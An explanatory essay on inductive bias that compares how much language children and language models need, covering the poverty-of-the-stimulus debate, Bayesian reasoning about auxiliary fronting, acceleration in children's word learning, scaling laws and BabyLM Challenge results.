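# What the gap between children and language models shows about inductive bias

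## What is an inductive bias, and why does language learning reveal it?

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its training data equally well. Computer scientists use the term for programs that learn from examples, and psychologists use it for people. Linguists have argued since the 1960s about what bias a child needs to learn a first language.

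Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, provide new evidence on that argument. Companies train them on trillions of words, while a child hears fewer than 100 million by the age of five, according to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026). This difference is the data gap. Both learn to produce grammatical sentences they have never encountered. A better inductive bias would explain why the child needs far fewer words, but richer input might too, since children also see, touch and converse.

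Every learner needs some bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). He called the set of generalizations that fit the examples the version space. Since they all fit, consistency cannot decide among them. A learner could just store the examples, but then it would have no prediction for any new case. More examples shrink the version space but still leave more than one generalization in it, and as *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out, a training sample is always finite. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the data are consistent with several different rules.

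### One question, two rules

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "is" or "will") to the front. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?" A child who hears thousands of such questions could infer at least two rules from them. The linear rule, "move the first auxiliary", depends only on word order. The hierarchical rule, "move the auxiliary of the main clause", depends on phrase structure, the way words form groups that sit inside larger groups. Both rules move the same word in "The man is happy", and also in "The little girl in the red dress is smiling", which has a longer subject but still only one auxiliary.

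"The man who is tall is happy" has two auxiliaries, and the first is in the clause "who is tall", inside the subject. The linear rule therefore gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", while the hierarchical rule gives "Is the man who is tall happy?" English speakers accept only the hierarchical version. The sentences that separate the rules have an auxiliary inside the subject, before the main one. Having two auxiliaries is not enough, since in "The man is happy that she is here" the main auxiliary comes first and both rules move it.

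Thomas (2002), in *Development of the concept of "the poverty of the stimulus"*, traces a close variant of this sentence, about a tall man in a room, to a 1975 book by the linguist Noam Chomsky. It has since become the field's standard example. It appeals partly because simplicity does not obviously favour the right answer. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, observe that a learner who knew nothing about human language might well find the linear rule simpler, because it requires only a sequence of words and no unseen phrases.

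Language is a good place to look for bias because linguists can write down the rival rules exactly and adults agree about sentences they have never heard. Recordings of speech to children also show roughly what evidence a child had. Questions that would distinguish the rival rules are rare in that speech, yet young children mostly form them correctly. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, Pearl (2021) finds this uniformity puzzling because we would expect different children to settle on different rules if several fit what they hear.

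### The arithmetic of a preference

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the problem exact. For a hypothesis h and data D,

P(h|D) ∝ P(D|h)P(h).

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive. P(D|h) is the likelihood, the probability of those data if the hypothesis is true. Their product is proportional to the posterior, P(h|D), which is the learner's new degree of belief in the hypothesis. To compare two hypotheses, one multiplies their prior odds by the ratio of their likelihoods.

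Suppose a learner begins with even odds between the hierarchical and the linear rule, and speakers produce the form their rule requires 99% of the time and slip into the other form 1% of the time. Someone turns "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" Both rules give that question the same probability, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them at 1 to 1. A thousand such questions would also leave them unchanged. A learner who started at 9 to 1 in favour of the linear rule would likewise stay at 9 to 1.

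Then someone asks "Is the man who is tall happy?" The probability of that form is 0.99 under the hierarchical rule and 0.01 under the linear rule, a ratio of 99. The learner who began at even odds now leans 99 to 1 towards the hierarchical rule, and the learner who leaned 9 to 1 towards the linear rule now leans 11 to 1 towards the hierarchical one. A second question of the same kind moves the learner who began at even odds to 9,801 to 1.

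The inductive bias enters this calculation through the prior. The prior alone determines which generalization the learner favors until there are data that distinguish between them, and it soon stops mattering after that. A bias can also do harm. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* notes that the version space always includes at least one generalization that gets every new case wrong. The linear rule is such a generalization for questions with an auxiliary inside the subject, so a learner who prefers it gets none of them right, while one who flips a coin gets half.

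Sentences that two grammars both allow can still be evidence for one of them, as Lasnik and Lidz (2016) show in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* by applying Bayes' rule to whole grammars. Shared data leave the odds unchanged only if both grammars give those data the same probability. For example, a looser rule, "move any auxiliary", allows both "Is the man who is tall happy?" and "Is the man who tall is happy?" If speakers who followed it chose at random, they would produce the grammatical form half the time. The hierarchical rule allows only that form, so each time the learner hears it, the odds for the hierarchical rule over the looser one double, ignoring slips. Starting from even odds, they reach 1,024 to 1 after ten hearings. Bayesian modellers call this the size principle. In Lasnik and Lidz's general version, one grammar generates a sentences and another generates the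 same ones plus b more, so each shared sentence has likelihood 1/a under the narrow grammar and 1/(a + b) under the wide one. A learner can therefore use what nobody says as evidence. The principle doesn't help a learner choose between the linear and hierarchical rules on simple questions, because each rule yields exactly one question per statement.

### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

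The poverty of the stimulus is the claim that children's input is too limited to explain the grammar they acquire without innate, language-specific biases. Chomsky developed it over some fifteen years. In a footnote in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he described the data a child works from as possibly "deficient in various respects". He also observed in that book that languages form questions by rearranging phrases and never by reversing the words or swapping every odd word with its even neighbour, though such operations are easy to state. Thomas found that the name first appeared in *Rules and Representations* (1980). Also in 1980, in a passage that Perfors and colleagues quote, Chomsky proposed that the mental notation in which children write grammatical rules cannot express "leftmost", so they never consider the linear rule.

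Yang and colleagues set out the argument in five steps:

1. A learner has to find the correct generalization, h₀, in a space of hypotheses H = {h₀, h₁, …, hₙ}.
2. The input is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and it eliminates few of the competitors.
3. Learners reliably arrive at h₀ all the same.
4. It is not obvious how a purely general learning procedure could tell h₀ from the other hypotheses on that input.
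5. Learners must therefore have language-specific biases that guide them to h₀.

In the running example, h₀ is the hierarchical rule, h₁ is the linear rule, and the input consists mostly of questions like "Is the man happy?"

Critics have disputed the claim about the input. Pullum and Scholz (2002) examined four standard cases in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* and concluded that none supported the argument. They reported finding questions that separate the rival rules in every corpus they had searched. Lasnik and Lidz reply that those corpora were newspaper text and that speech to children contains far fewer such questions. They add that even a child who hears "Is the man who is tall happy?" can rule out only one rival, since "Move the last auxiliary" also fits that question. This second reply is sound, but it weakens the argument somewhat. Rival rules will fit any finite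 body of data, in language or any other kind of learning, so their survival shows that learners need a bias, but not that the bias concerns language.

Evidence about a construction can be direct, meaning examples of the construction itself, or indirect, meaning examples of related ones. The construction here is a question with an auxiliary inside its subject, such as "Is the man who is tall happy?" A child may never hear that question but still hear "the man who is tall" used as a unit in many other places, as the subject of one sentence and the object of another. Perfors and colleagues tested what an ideal learner could do with indirect evidence. Their Bayesian learner could represent both linear and hierarchical grammars and began with no preference between the two types. It compared whole grammars on a corpus of child-directed speech, the transcribed talk of adults to young children, and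 traded each grammar's simplicity against its fit to the corpus. It favored a hierarchical grammar, even with as little as a few hours of conversation. That grammar also generated the correct form of the two-auxiliary question, which the corpus did not contain.

Lasnik and Lidz object that the grammars being compared contained no movement rules, whereas the original argument concerned how movement rules work. The objection is fair, and Perfors and colleagues say they did not set out to explain auxiliary fronting. But they did show that ordinary speech can lead a learner able to represent both phrases and mere word order to favour phrases. The learner would still need a further step to reach a rule for moving auxiliaries, though a smaller one than if it started from nothing.

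### Nativist and empiricist readings

A reader can accept the first three of the five steps and conclude only that children have some bias, not that it is specific to language. Perfors and colleagues argue that the facts about children show that some abstract knowledge must constrain their generalizations. To conclude that this knowledge is innate, one must also show that a child could not have learned it earlier. Pearl likewise distinguishes "prior" from "innate" knowledge, since a three-year-old brings to a new construction everything she worked out at two. But earlier learning cannot explain everything. Kittens and rocks do not learn English from exposure to it, so something in the child must be there from the start.

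Both camps therefore accept that children have some innate endowment. Nativists hold that part of it serves language alone, while empiricists hold that general capacities suffice, such as tracking which words occur together or inferring what a speaker means. Pearl suggests "non-linguistic nativism" as a more accurate name for the empiricist view. Chomsky gives the nativist case in its recent form in *Poverty of Stimulus* (2012). He distinguishes genetic factors specific to language, which he calls universal grammar, from general cognitive capacities and from laws of nature such as computational efficiency. Without universal grammar, he argues, it would be a miracle that every infant picks out the linguistic part of a confused environment while other animals, faced with the same data, never begin to. But the comparison with animals doesn't show that the capacity is specific to language, because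 a general capacity that only humans have would produce the same contrast.

An experiment that Lasnik and Lidz describe gives more direct evidence of a bias. Takahashi and Lidz invented a miniature language of meaningless words whose sentences had nested phrases. Adults learned where the phrases began and ended from the language's statistics alone after 36 minutes of listening, and 18-month-old infants did so after two minutes. The experimenters then made a version in which phrases could repeat, drop out or be replaced by a stand-in word, but never moved to another position. Both age groups still distinguished new sentences in which a whole phrase had moved from those in which only a fragment had. Nothing in the sentences they had heard could have taught them this distinction, which Lasnik and Lidz attribute to the architecture of the language faculty. But the adults already spoke a language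 and the infants had been listening to one for a year and a half, so the experiment establishes a prior preference without showing where it came from.

### Hard limits and soft preferences

Biases differ in how strictly they constrain the learner, as well as in whether they are specific to language. Chomsky's 1980 proposal, a notation that cannot express "leftmost", is a hard limit. In Bayesian terms, it gives the linear rule a prior of zero, which no amount of data can raise. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives an example from statistics. A program that can only fit straight lines, y = Ax + B, will keep making errors on data that follow y = x², however many points it receives.

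Enough evidence can overturn a soft preference. At the 1% error rate used above, a learner who starts at 999 to 1 against the hierarchical rule needs only two separating questions to reach nearly 10 to 1 in its favour. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that soft preferences, which favour some solutions without excluding any that might describe the data, are generally the better design. Older nativist arguments often treated innate knowledge as a limit on what the child can represent. Perfors and colleagues explain that this seemed natural because, if a learner can only discard rules that contradict the data, the only way to steer it is to remove rules in advance. A learner that weighs probabilities can keep the linear rule available and still not choose it.

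Soft preferences also tie bias to the amount of data. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) treats the two as a trade-off, and measures the bias a task requires as the information needed to specify the rules that generalize well, beyond what the training data already supply. If two equally likely rules fit the data and one is right, the learner must supply one bit. With 1,024 such rules, it must supply ten. Each additional sentence that distinguishes between the rules can reduce the number of bits the learner must supply. The data gap is therefore relevant to inductive bias because a learner that gets by with less text has to make up the difference from its own preferences or from another kind of input.

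### Where a network's biases come from

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training starts from random weights. At each position, the program computes a penalty, the surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is one bit for a word with probability 1/2 and ten bits for a word with probability 1/1,024. A procedure called the optimizer then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and the cycle repeats across the whole training text. Engineers call this long phase pretraining. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, targeted set of text. Nobody gives the network a rule about auxiliaries at any point, so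 its preference between the linear and the hierarchical rule has to come from some other part of the setup.

One source of inductive bias is the architecture, the fixed plan of the calculation. A 5-gram model is strictly limited to predicting each word from the four before it. When it reaches "happy" in "Is the man who is tall happy?", it can use "man who is tall" but not the opening "Is". A transformer, the design behind current language models, can use every earlier word in the passage. It can express both rules, so any preference it has between them is soft. Networks also tend towards simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports tests on networks that learned to classify images from small training sets of 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 photographs. Even a modest weakening of the preference for simplicity could make performance on new images dramatically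 worse. In grammar, a preference for simplicity doesn't by itself determine which rule a network will favour, because the linear rule is simpler for questions alone, while the hierarchical rule may be simpler for English as a whole.

The training objective matters because it determines which errors the network is trained to reduce. A network trained only to convert statements into questions gets feedback on questions, while one trained to predict every next word gets feedback on every sentence, including all the indirect evidence about phrases. The optimizer also matters, because many settings of the weights fit the training text about equally well and the optimizer stops at whichever one its path reaches. That path depends partly on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so two otherwise identical runs can end with different rules.

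Data can be a source of bias, even though a bias operates when the data do not decide, because data can leave a choice open and still shape how the learner makes it. A text full of nested phrases can make the hierarchical rule easier to arrive at even if it contains no separating questions. Earlier training works in a similar way. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, proved that, under certain restrictions, a learner that practises on enough related tasks can find a set of hypotheses that also works well on new tasks of the same family. What a learner picks up in one phase then acts as bias in the next, so a network starts fine-tuning with whatever preferences pretraining left, much as Pearl's three-year-old starts with what she learned at two.

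### Testing a preference with minimal pairs

To find out which rule a network has learned, researchers use minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They compute the model's perplexity on each sentence, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity, which for sentences of equal length means that the model assigns it a higher probability. "Is the man who is tall happy?" and "Is the man who tall is happy?" contain the same seven words, so word frequency alone cannot explain the result. Over many such pairs, a model that followed the hierarchical rule would score near 100%, one with no preference near 50%, and one that followed the linear rule near zero. Yang and colleagues use 500 pairs for each of nine sentence types and average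 over three random seeds.

Passing the test does not prove that the model has the rule. The sequence "who tall" hardly ever occurs in English, so a model that tracks only which words follow which could reject the wrong question for that reason. Perfors and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which Reali and Christiansen found that models built on two-word and three-word sequences in child-directed speech classified 96% of their test sentences correctly, with no representation of clauses. Carefully chosen sentence pairs remove this shortcut. Yang and colleagues, for example, pair "Will the man who did read the book leave?" with a version that fronts "did" and leaves "will" in place. Removing "did" leaves "who read", which is ordinary English, so the model can't reject the wrong question because of an unusual sequence there.

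If the training text contains many separating questions, passing the test shows only that the model learned from them, as the Bayesian learner did after a single example. Yang and colleagues therefore removed the sentences they count as direct evidence from one version of their training text. A network trained on that version can still learn to prefer "Is the man who is tall happy?", but only through indirect evidence and its own inductive bias.

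## How much more language do networks need than children?

Measuring the data gap requires counting the words a child hears and the words a network reads, and both counts are rough.

### Counting a child's words

To estimate how much language a child hears, researchers record families at home, transcribe the speech and calculate the number of words per hour. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, pooled manual transcripts of 42 children from Hart and Risley (1995) and Sperry and colleagues (2019). Adults spoke an average of 1,537 words an hour to these children. If a child is awake 12 hours a day, or about 365 hours a month, that is 561,000 words a month. At this rate, a child hears about 20 million words by the age of three and 34 million by five.

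One standard deviation changes the number of words a child hears by a factor of 1.71, so by age five a child one standard deviation above the average has heard about 58 million words, and a child one standard deviation below has heard about 20 million. Frank also gives a wider range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month, or 6 to 60 million by age five. At the average rate, a child hears 81 million words in twelve years, so a round figure of 100 million by adolescence is generous for most children, though those in the most talkative households would exceed it.

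The estimate assumes twelve hours of exposure a day, which is a guess, and a constant rate. Frank checked the rate against four other sets of recordings, made with wearable recorders or head-mounted cameras, and found no significant change between 8 and 36 months. Applying that rate to older children is an extrapolation, and those who can read also encounter words in print. The estimate counts all words equally, although a remark overheard from another room probably teaches less than one about the toy in the child's hand. These errors might change the total severalfold, but the gap between children and language models is much larger than that.

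### What the ratio leaves out

Even open-source models routinely train on trillions of words, according to Frank. The table compares corpora of 10¹² and 10¹³ words with what a child has heard by age five.

| Words a child hears per month | Total by age five | Ratio for 10¹² words | Ratio for 10¹³ words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 million | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
| 561,000 (average) | 34 million | 30,000 | 300,000 |
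| 1,000,000 | 60 million | 17,000 | 170,000 |

The ratio thus ranges from about 17,000 to 1.7 million, and it may be higher for the largest models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, mention hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two tokens per word, as in Frank's corpus, that would be on the order of 10¹⁴ words, or about 3 million times what an average five-year-old has heard.

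However, all these ratios compare a child with the amount of text developers choose to use, and a network may need much less than that to learn one language. The same text also trains a large model in chemistry, computer code and dozens of other languages. A fairer comparison would train a network on as many words as a child receives and test it only on what a child can do. Frank told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers begin to produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, becomes "a nonsense generator" on 30 million (quoted by Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). But Frank was judging conversation, and a network that produces nonsense may still have learned a good deal of grammar.

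Cost explains part of the ratio. For a fixed budget of computation, the Chinchilla optimum is the best balance between a model's size and the length of its training text. Patel and Han report that frontier models, the most capable of their day, train on up to 100 times more text than this optimum. Developers accept the extra training because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. A larger model could reach the same loss with fewer words, but we cannot simply divide the ratio by 100, because the same small model would be worse with a hundredth of the text.

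Frank's networks went through their text 20 times, so a network with a corpus of 24 million words processed 480 million. A child hears each utterance once. For small networks, the gap in words processed is therefore wider than the gap in distinct text. Rereading is also not a full substitute for new text. Patel and Han cite evidence that training on dozens of passes over a heavily filtered corpus produces a worse model than training on a larger corpus of lower average quality.

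One could also object that evolution counts as earlier training, since hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped a newborn's brain, while a network starts from random weights. But no distant ancestor heard English, and the same child would have learned Japanese in another home. Selection can also pass on only what fits in the genome, whose three billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, whereas a trillion words of text take up several terabytes. Evolution must therefore have supplied mostly a way of learning, or an inductive bias. This plausibly explains the child's advantage, but children still need less language than networks do.

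### How fast children speed up

A ratio taken at one age also doesn't show how the pace of learning changes. Two learners may know the same number of words after 20 million words of input, even though one is slowing down and the other is speeding up. Frank set out to measure this change in children and networks.

The data on children come from the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories, checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. Frank used five longitudinal datasets (three in American English, one in Norwegian and one in Japanese) covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Every child had at least three checklists. A single one cannot show whether a child with many words has learned efficiently all along or has recently sped up.

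Frank's model extends an older idea in which each word is a bucket and each hearing of the word adds a drop. When the bucket is full, the child has learned the word. The probability that child i says word j is

P = exp(θᵢ − δⱼ) / (1 + exp(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the child's ability and δⱼ is the difficulty of the word. Ability depends on age t:

θᵢ(t) = ξᵢ + κᵢ log(t/a₀) + log H.

Here ξᵢ is the child's baseline efficiency, a₀ is a reference age of 18 months, and H is the 365 waking hours in a month. The exponent κᵢ determines how steeply ability rises with age.

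The odds that a child says a word, P/(1 − P), equal exp(θᵢ − δⱼ), so they grow in proportion to t^κ. Doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by 2^κ and roughly doubles the number of words she has heard. If κ = 1, each word she hears therefore adds roughly the same amount to the odds. Frank's estimates of κ for the five datasets range from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550 to 10,000. Suppose the odds that a one-year-old says a certain word are 1 to 1,000. If κ = 1, the odds at age two are 2 to 1,000. If κ = 10.6, they are about 1.55 to 1, a probability of 61%.

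A model without acceleration fits these children badly. It only fits the checklists if the ages at which children learn the words range from 5 months to 254 months (about 21 years), compared with 14 to 35 months in the accelerating model. Frank also used the models to predict the next checklist, three months later, from earlier ones for 371 Norwegian children with at least six checklists each. Allowing for acceleration improved the forecast for 84% of the children when the model had two earlier checklists, and for 92% when it had five. Giving each child her own rate of acceleration did not improve the forecast, even with five earlier checklists. The evidence for acceleration in general is therefore strong, but these data are too sparse to show how much any one child accelerates.

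For comparison, Frank trained networks of the GPT-2 design, with 124 million weights, on child-directed speech. The full corpus had 24 million words, about what a three-year-old has heard. Because a single training run goes over the same text many times, Frank also trained 180 networks, ten on each of 18 corpora ranging from 500,000 words to all 24 million. For each of 609 checklist words, Frank tracked how surprisal fell as the corpus grew, fitted an S-shaped curve and converted its slope into the units of κ. The odds here are the part of the fall that has happened divided by the part still to come.

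The median κ for the networks was 1.16, which means that doubling their data multiplied the odds by a little over 2. The same curve-fitting gave median values between 6.3 and 10.2 for the children, before a correction that raises them, so the statistical method does not explain the difference. The networks' result is not limited to GPT-2 or to child-directed speech, since earlier results for four network designs trained on books and Wikipedia were similar.

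### Constant returns and the scaling law

A κ near 1 agrees with a regularity that engineers had already found in language models. A scaling law describes how loss, the average surprisal on new text, falls as the training text grows:

L = E + B/D^β.

D is the number of words in the training text, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of data can remove, because language is never fully predictable. B and β are constants fitted to the measurements. For the networks trained on child-directed speech, Frank found E ≈ 2.94, B ≈ 312 and β ≈ 0.32. Loss is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2.

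Differentiating the law gives the return on additional data:

−dL/d(ln D) = β(L − E).

Dividing both sides by L − E, the loss remaining above the floor, leaves β. A given percentage increase in data therefore always removes the same share of the remaining loss, however much the network has already learned. With β = 0.32, each doubling removes about 20%. Between 500,000 and 24 million words, the remaining loss falls from about 4.7 nats to 1.4. If the curve continued, reducing it to 0.14 nats would take about 1,300 times as much text, or about 32 billion words. This constant proportional reduction is one reason good prediction requires such large corpora.

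Frank calculated the same quantity for children, using the negative logarithm of the probability that a child says each word as the loss. A child's proportional return rises with age towards her own κ. The S-shaped curve accounts for part of that rise, because even a child with κ = 1 would show increasing returns as she ran out of words to learn on the checklist. But her returns could never exceed 1, whereas the returns of a child with κ = 11 exceed 1 while she still has much of the checklist left to learn.

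### Why children might speed up

Maturation is one possible explanation. Memory and processing speed both improve over the first three years, and a child who recognizes familiar words faster has more time to process unfamiliar words nearby. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank and Zettersten, 2026) combined data from many experiments and found that word recognition improves continuously up to age five and is closely tied to vocabulary. This is consistent with the maturation explanation but does not establish it, because a larger vocabulary might also make recognition faster.

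Another candidate is learning to learn. A child who knows "cup" can guess that an unfamiliar word refers to the other object on the table. She can also use grammar, or what the speaker seems to want, to narrow down a word's meaning. Frank mentions evidence against the simplest version of this idea from an earlier model by Mitchell and McMurray. In that model, known words made new ones easier to learn, but this could not make learning accelerate unless the distribution of word difficulties already did. Learning general habits of inference might still cause acceleration.

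Changes in the input look less promising. The hourly rate of speech stays about the same, and parents do not usually adjust their language closely to a child's level. Ordering a network's training text by age or simplicity has not improved its performance either. Frank leaves open whether richer interaction with caregivers contributes.

In Frank's model, a fixed inductive bias that made every hearing more informative by the same factor would raise efficiency (ξ) but not acceleration (κ). A high κ therefore suggests something that changes as the child grows, such as a maturing brain or a bias she acquires from the language she already knows. An innate bias may still explain how she gets started, but to explain why she speeds up, it would have to strengthen with age or help her learn better biases.

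The exact values of κ are uncertain. Parents report what a child says, so the checklists also record her growing ability to pronounce words she already understood. The networks are tested on how well they predict a word, which differs from saying it to ask for something. The size of κ also depends on counting input from birth. If infants retained nothing useful from their first ten months, a 20-month-old would have ten months of useful input instead of twenty, and the same growth would give a κ about half as large, though still well above 1.

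A more serious weakness is that the study does not manipulate the supposed causes. Age, experience and brain development advance together in these children, so a good statistical fit cannot separate them. Frank acknowledges this and calls for more work to test the accumulator as a mechanism. The networks follow designs from 2019 or earlier, and the study does not show whether a network could learn to learn words with other training. The result also concerns vocabulary, which develops closely with grammar, but learning words does not require a choice between rules such as the linear and the hierarchical one.

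### Data efficiency at the frontier

Language models have improved greatly since GPT-2, but most measures of that progress concern computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the computation needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data, and estimates the reduction at several-fold a year. Computation depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text, so a new method can reduce computation even if the model needs just as much text.

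Patel and Han tried to separate the sources of progress by training small models with different combinations of published training recipes and public text corpora, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The progress they measured therefore came more from collecting and filtering text than from models that learn better. Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb lower-quality text. They add that new designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible.

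Since the beginning of 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster than before. Pachocki (2026) published the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed them as a basis for shared safety standards. They are given as log-perplexity, the average surprisal per token, again in nats. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced major results in mathematics. The probability of the typical next token therefore rose from 37% under GPT-3.5 to 47% under the recent model.

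Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

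These measurements give loss by date, so they cannot show whether OpenAI's models make better use of data or simply received more computation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have liked to see the same plot against training computation. Judging data efficiency would also require the number of words each model read. The scaling law shows how widely that number could vary. Suppose, for illustration, that β were 0.32 for OpenAI's models as well and that their size did not matter. With no improvement in the learner, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about four times as much text if the floor E were 0.5, and about fifty times as much if it were 0.7.

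Both causes probably contributed. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied its unused computing power and two years of accumulated research. This is conjecture, but it would explain the flat stretch before the drop. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The post also mentions doubts about the measurements, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and the test set is small.

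According to Techkoll, loss at Anthropic also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that pretraining loss does not cover the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's test text is computer code, so a lower loss on it is weak evidence of how many words a model needs to learn English.

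The clearest available figure for improvement in the learner itself is therefore Patel and Han's factor of 3.7 over six years, which measures savings in computation rather than words. If it had all been a saving in words, a data gap of 30,000 to 1 would have shrunk to about 8,000 to 1.

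## How much grammar can networks learn from a child's quantity of text?

Since 2023, the annual BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train networks on no more words than a child hears and then test the networks' grammar. The competition's stated aims are to find training methods that need less text and to understand what makes children so efficient (BabyLM, 2026).

### Budgets and training text

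Entrants can train on up to 100 million words in the Strict track or 10 million in Strict-Small. At the average rate Frank gives, a child hears 10 million words in about 18 months and 100 million in about 15 years.

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge supply a corpus. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 100-million-word version contains 29 million words from CHILDES (an archive of conversations with children), 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia and 9 million from recorded conversations between adults.

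Entrants may also assemble their own text, so the budget limits only the number of words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) calculate in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that child-directed speech made up only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text. Its developers mixed the BabyLM corpus with equal parts of FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style passages written by a much larger language model. Such passages may pass on some of what the larger model learned from far more text than any child hears.

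In the first two rounds, entrants could also train on the same text as many times as they liked. Since 2025, a Strict-Small model may process at most 100 million words in total and a Strict model at most a billion, which usually means ten passes through the corpus. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for the cap in *BabyLM Turns 4*: children do not hear everything hundreds of times, and unlimited passes favour teams with more computers. The cap limits training compute only loosely, because a team can still use a larger network that does more calculation per word.

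The organisers added a track for text with images in 2024 and one for learning from a teacher model in 2025. No entry in the image track beat the baselines, and no entry in the teacher track beat the text-only models. In 2026 the organisers merged both into the main tracks and added a multilingual track in their place.

### What the tests measure

The main grammar test is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 12 areas of grammar. For example, a model should give "Many girls insulted themselves" a higher probability than "Many girls insulted herself". Guessing scores 50%. For comparison, twenty paid judges each assessed 335 pairs. Bazin and colleagues put individual human agreement at close to 90% and the judges' combined score at 96%.

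EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) tests whether a model's predictions change correctly with the context. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left, the piano is on Ali's right, but if Ali turns right, it is on Ali's left. A model that has learned only grammar will score about 50%, because both conclusions are grammatical.

Other tests measure language understanding. (Super)GLUE involves fine-tuning each model on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In Entity Tracking, the model reads about objects moving between numbered boxes and picks the correct description of what one box now contains from five options, so guessing scores 20%.

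In 2025 the organisers added tests of human-likeness, which ask whether a model behaves as people do:

- For reading times, they check whether words with high surprisal are also the words that people take longer to read.
- For word learning, they save copies of the model during training and compare the order in which it learns words with the order in which children do.
- For invented words, they compare the model's preferences with people's. The past tense of "veed" might be "veeded", "ved" or "vode", and the noun from "cormasive" might be "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity".

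The 2026 evaluation kept reading times and word learning but dropped the invented words. Its reading score measures how much of the variation in reading times the model explains after accounting for word length, frequency and similar factors, so a low score can still be a useful result. If those factors explain 20% of the variation and adding surprisal raises this to 24%, the score is 0.04/0.80, or 5%.

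### Four rounds of results

The table gives BLiMP accuracy in per cent. The figures up to 2025 come from Bazin and colleagues. MiniBERTa predates the challenge and was trained on Wikipedia and books. The organisers train GPT-2 as a simple baseline.

| Round | Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | MiniBERTa | 73 | – |
| 2023 | ELC-BERT (winner) | 80 | – |
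| 2024 | GPT-BERT (winner) | 81 | 86 |
| 2025 | GPT-2 (baseline) | – | 75 |
| 2026 | GPT-2 (baseline) | 65 | – |
| 2026 | GPT-BERT (baseline) | 72 | – |
| 2026 | Best of the leading entries | 73 | 81 |

By 2024, a network trained on 100 million words of text scored within a few points of an individual human judge on BLiMP. Most of this ability needs much less text. GPT-BERT scored 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million, so the extra text removed only about a quarter of its errors. Bazin and colleagues report that models do not improve significantly with 100 million words where they do badly after 10 million, and that their accuracy stays at a similar level where they already do well.

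The 2025 round drew 32 models. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the new cap as a baseline, and no Strict entry beat it. Its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tests, against 58.4 for the winning entry and 55.4 for GPT-2. In Strict-Small, the winner reached 58.3, one point above the best GPT-BERT. Charpentier and colleagues also compared the entries with a Llama model of 70 billion weights. Some Strict models came close to it on BLiMP but were well behind on (Super)GLUE. The data gap therefore has little effect on scores for core grammar and a larger effect on scores for understanding.

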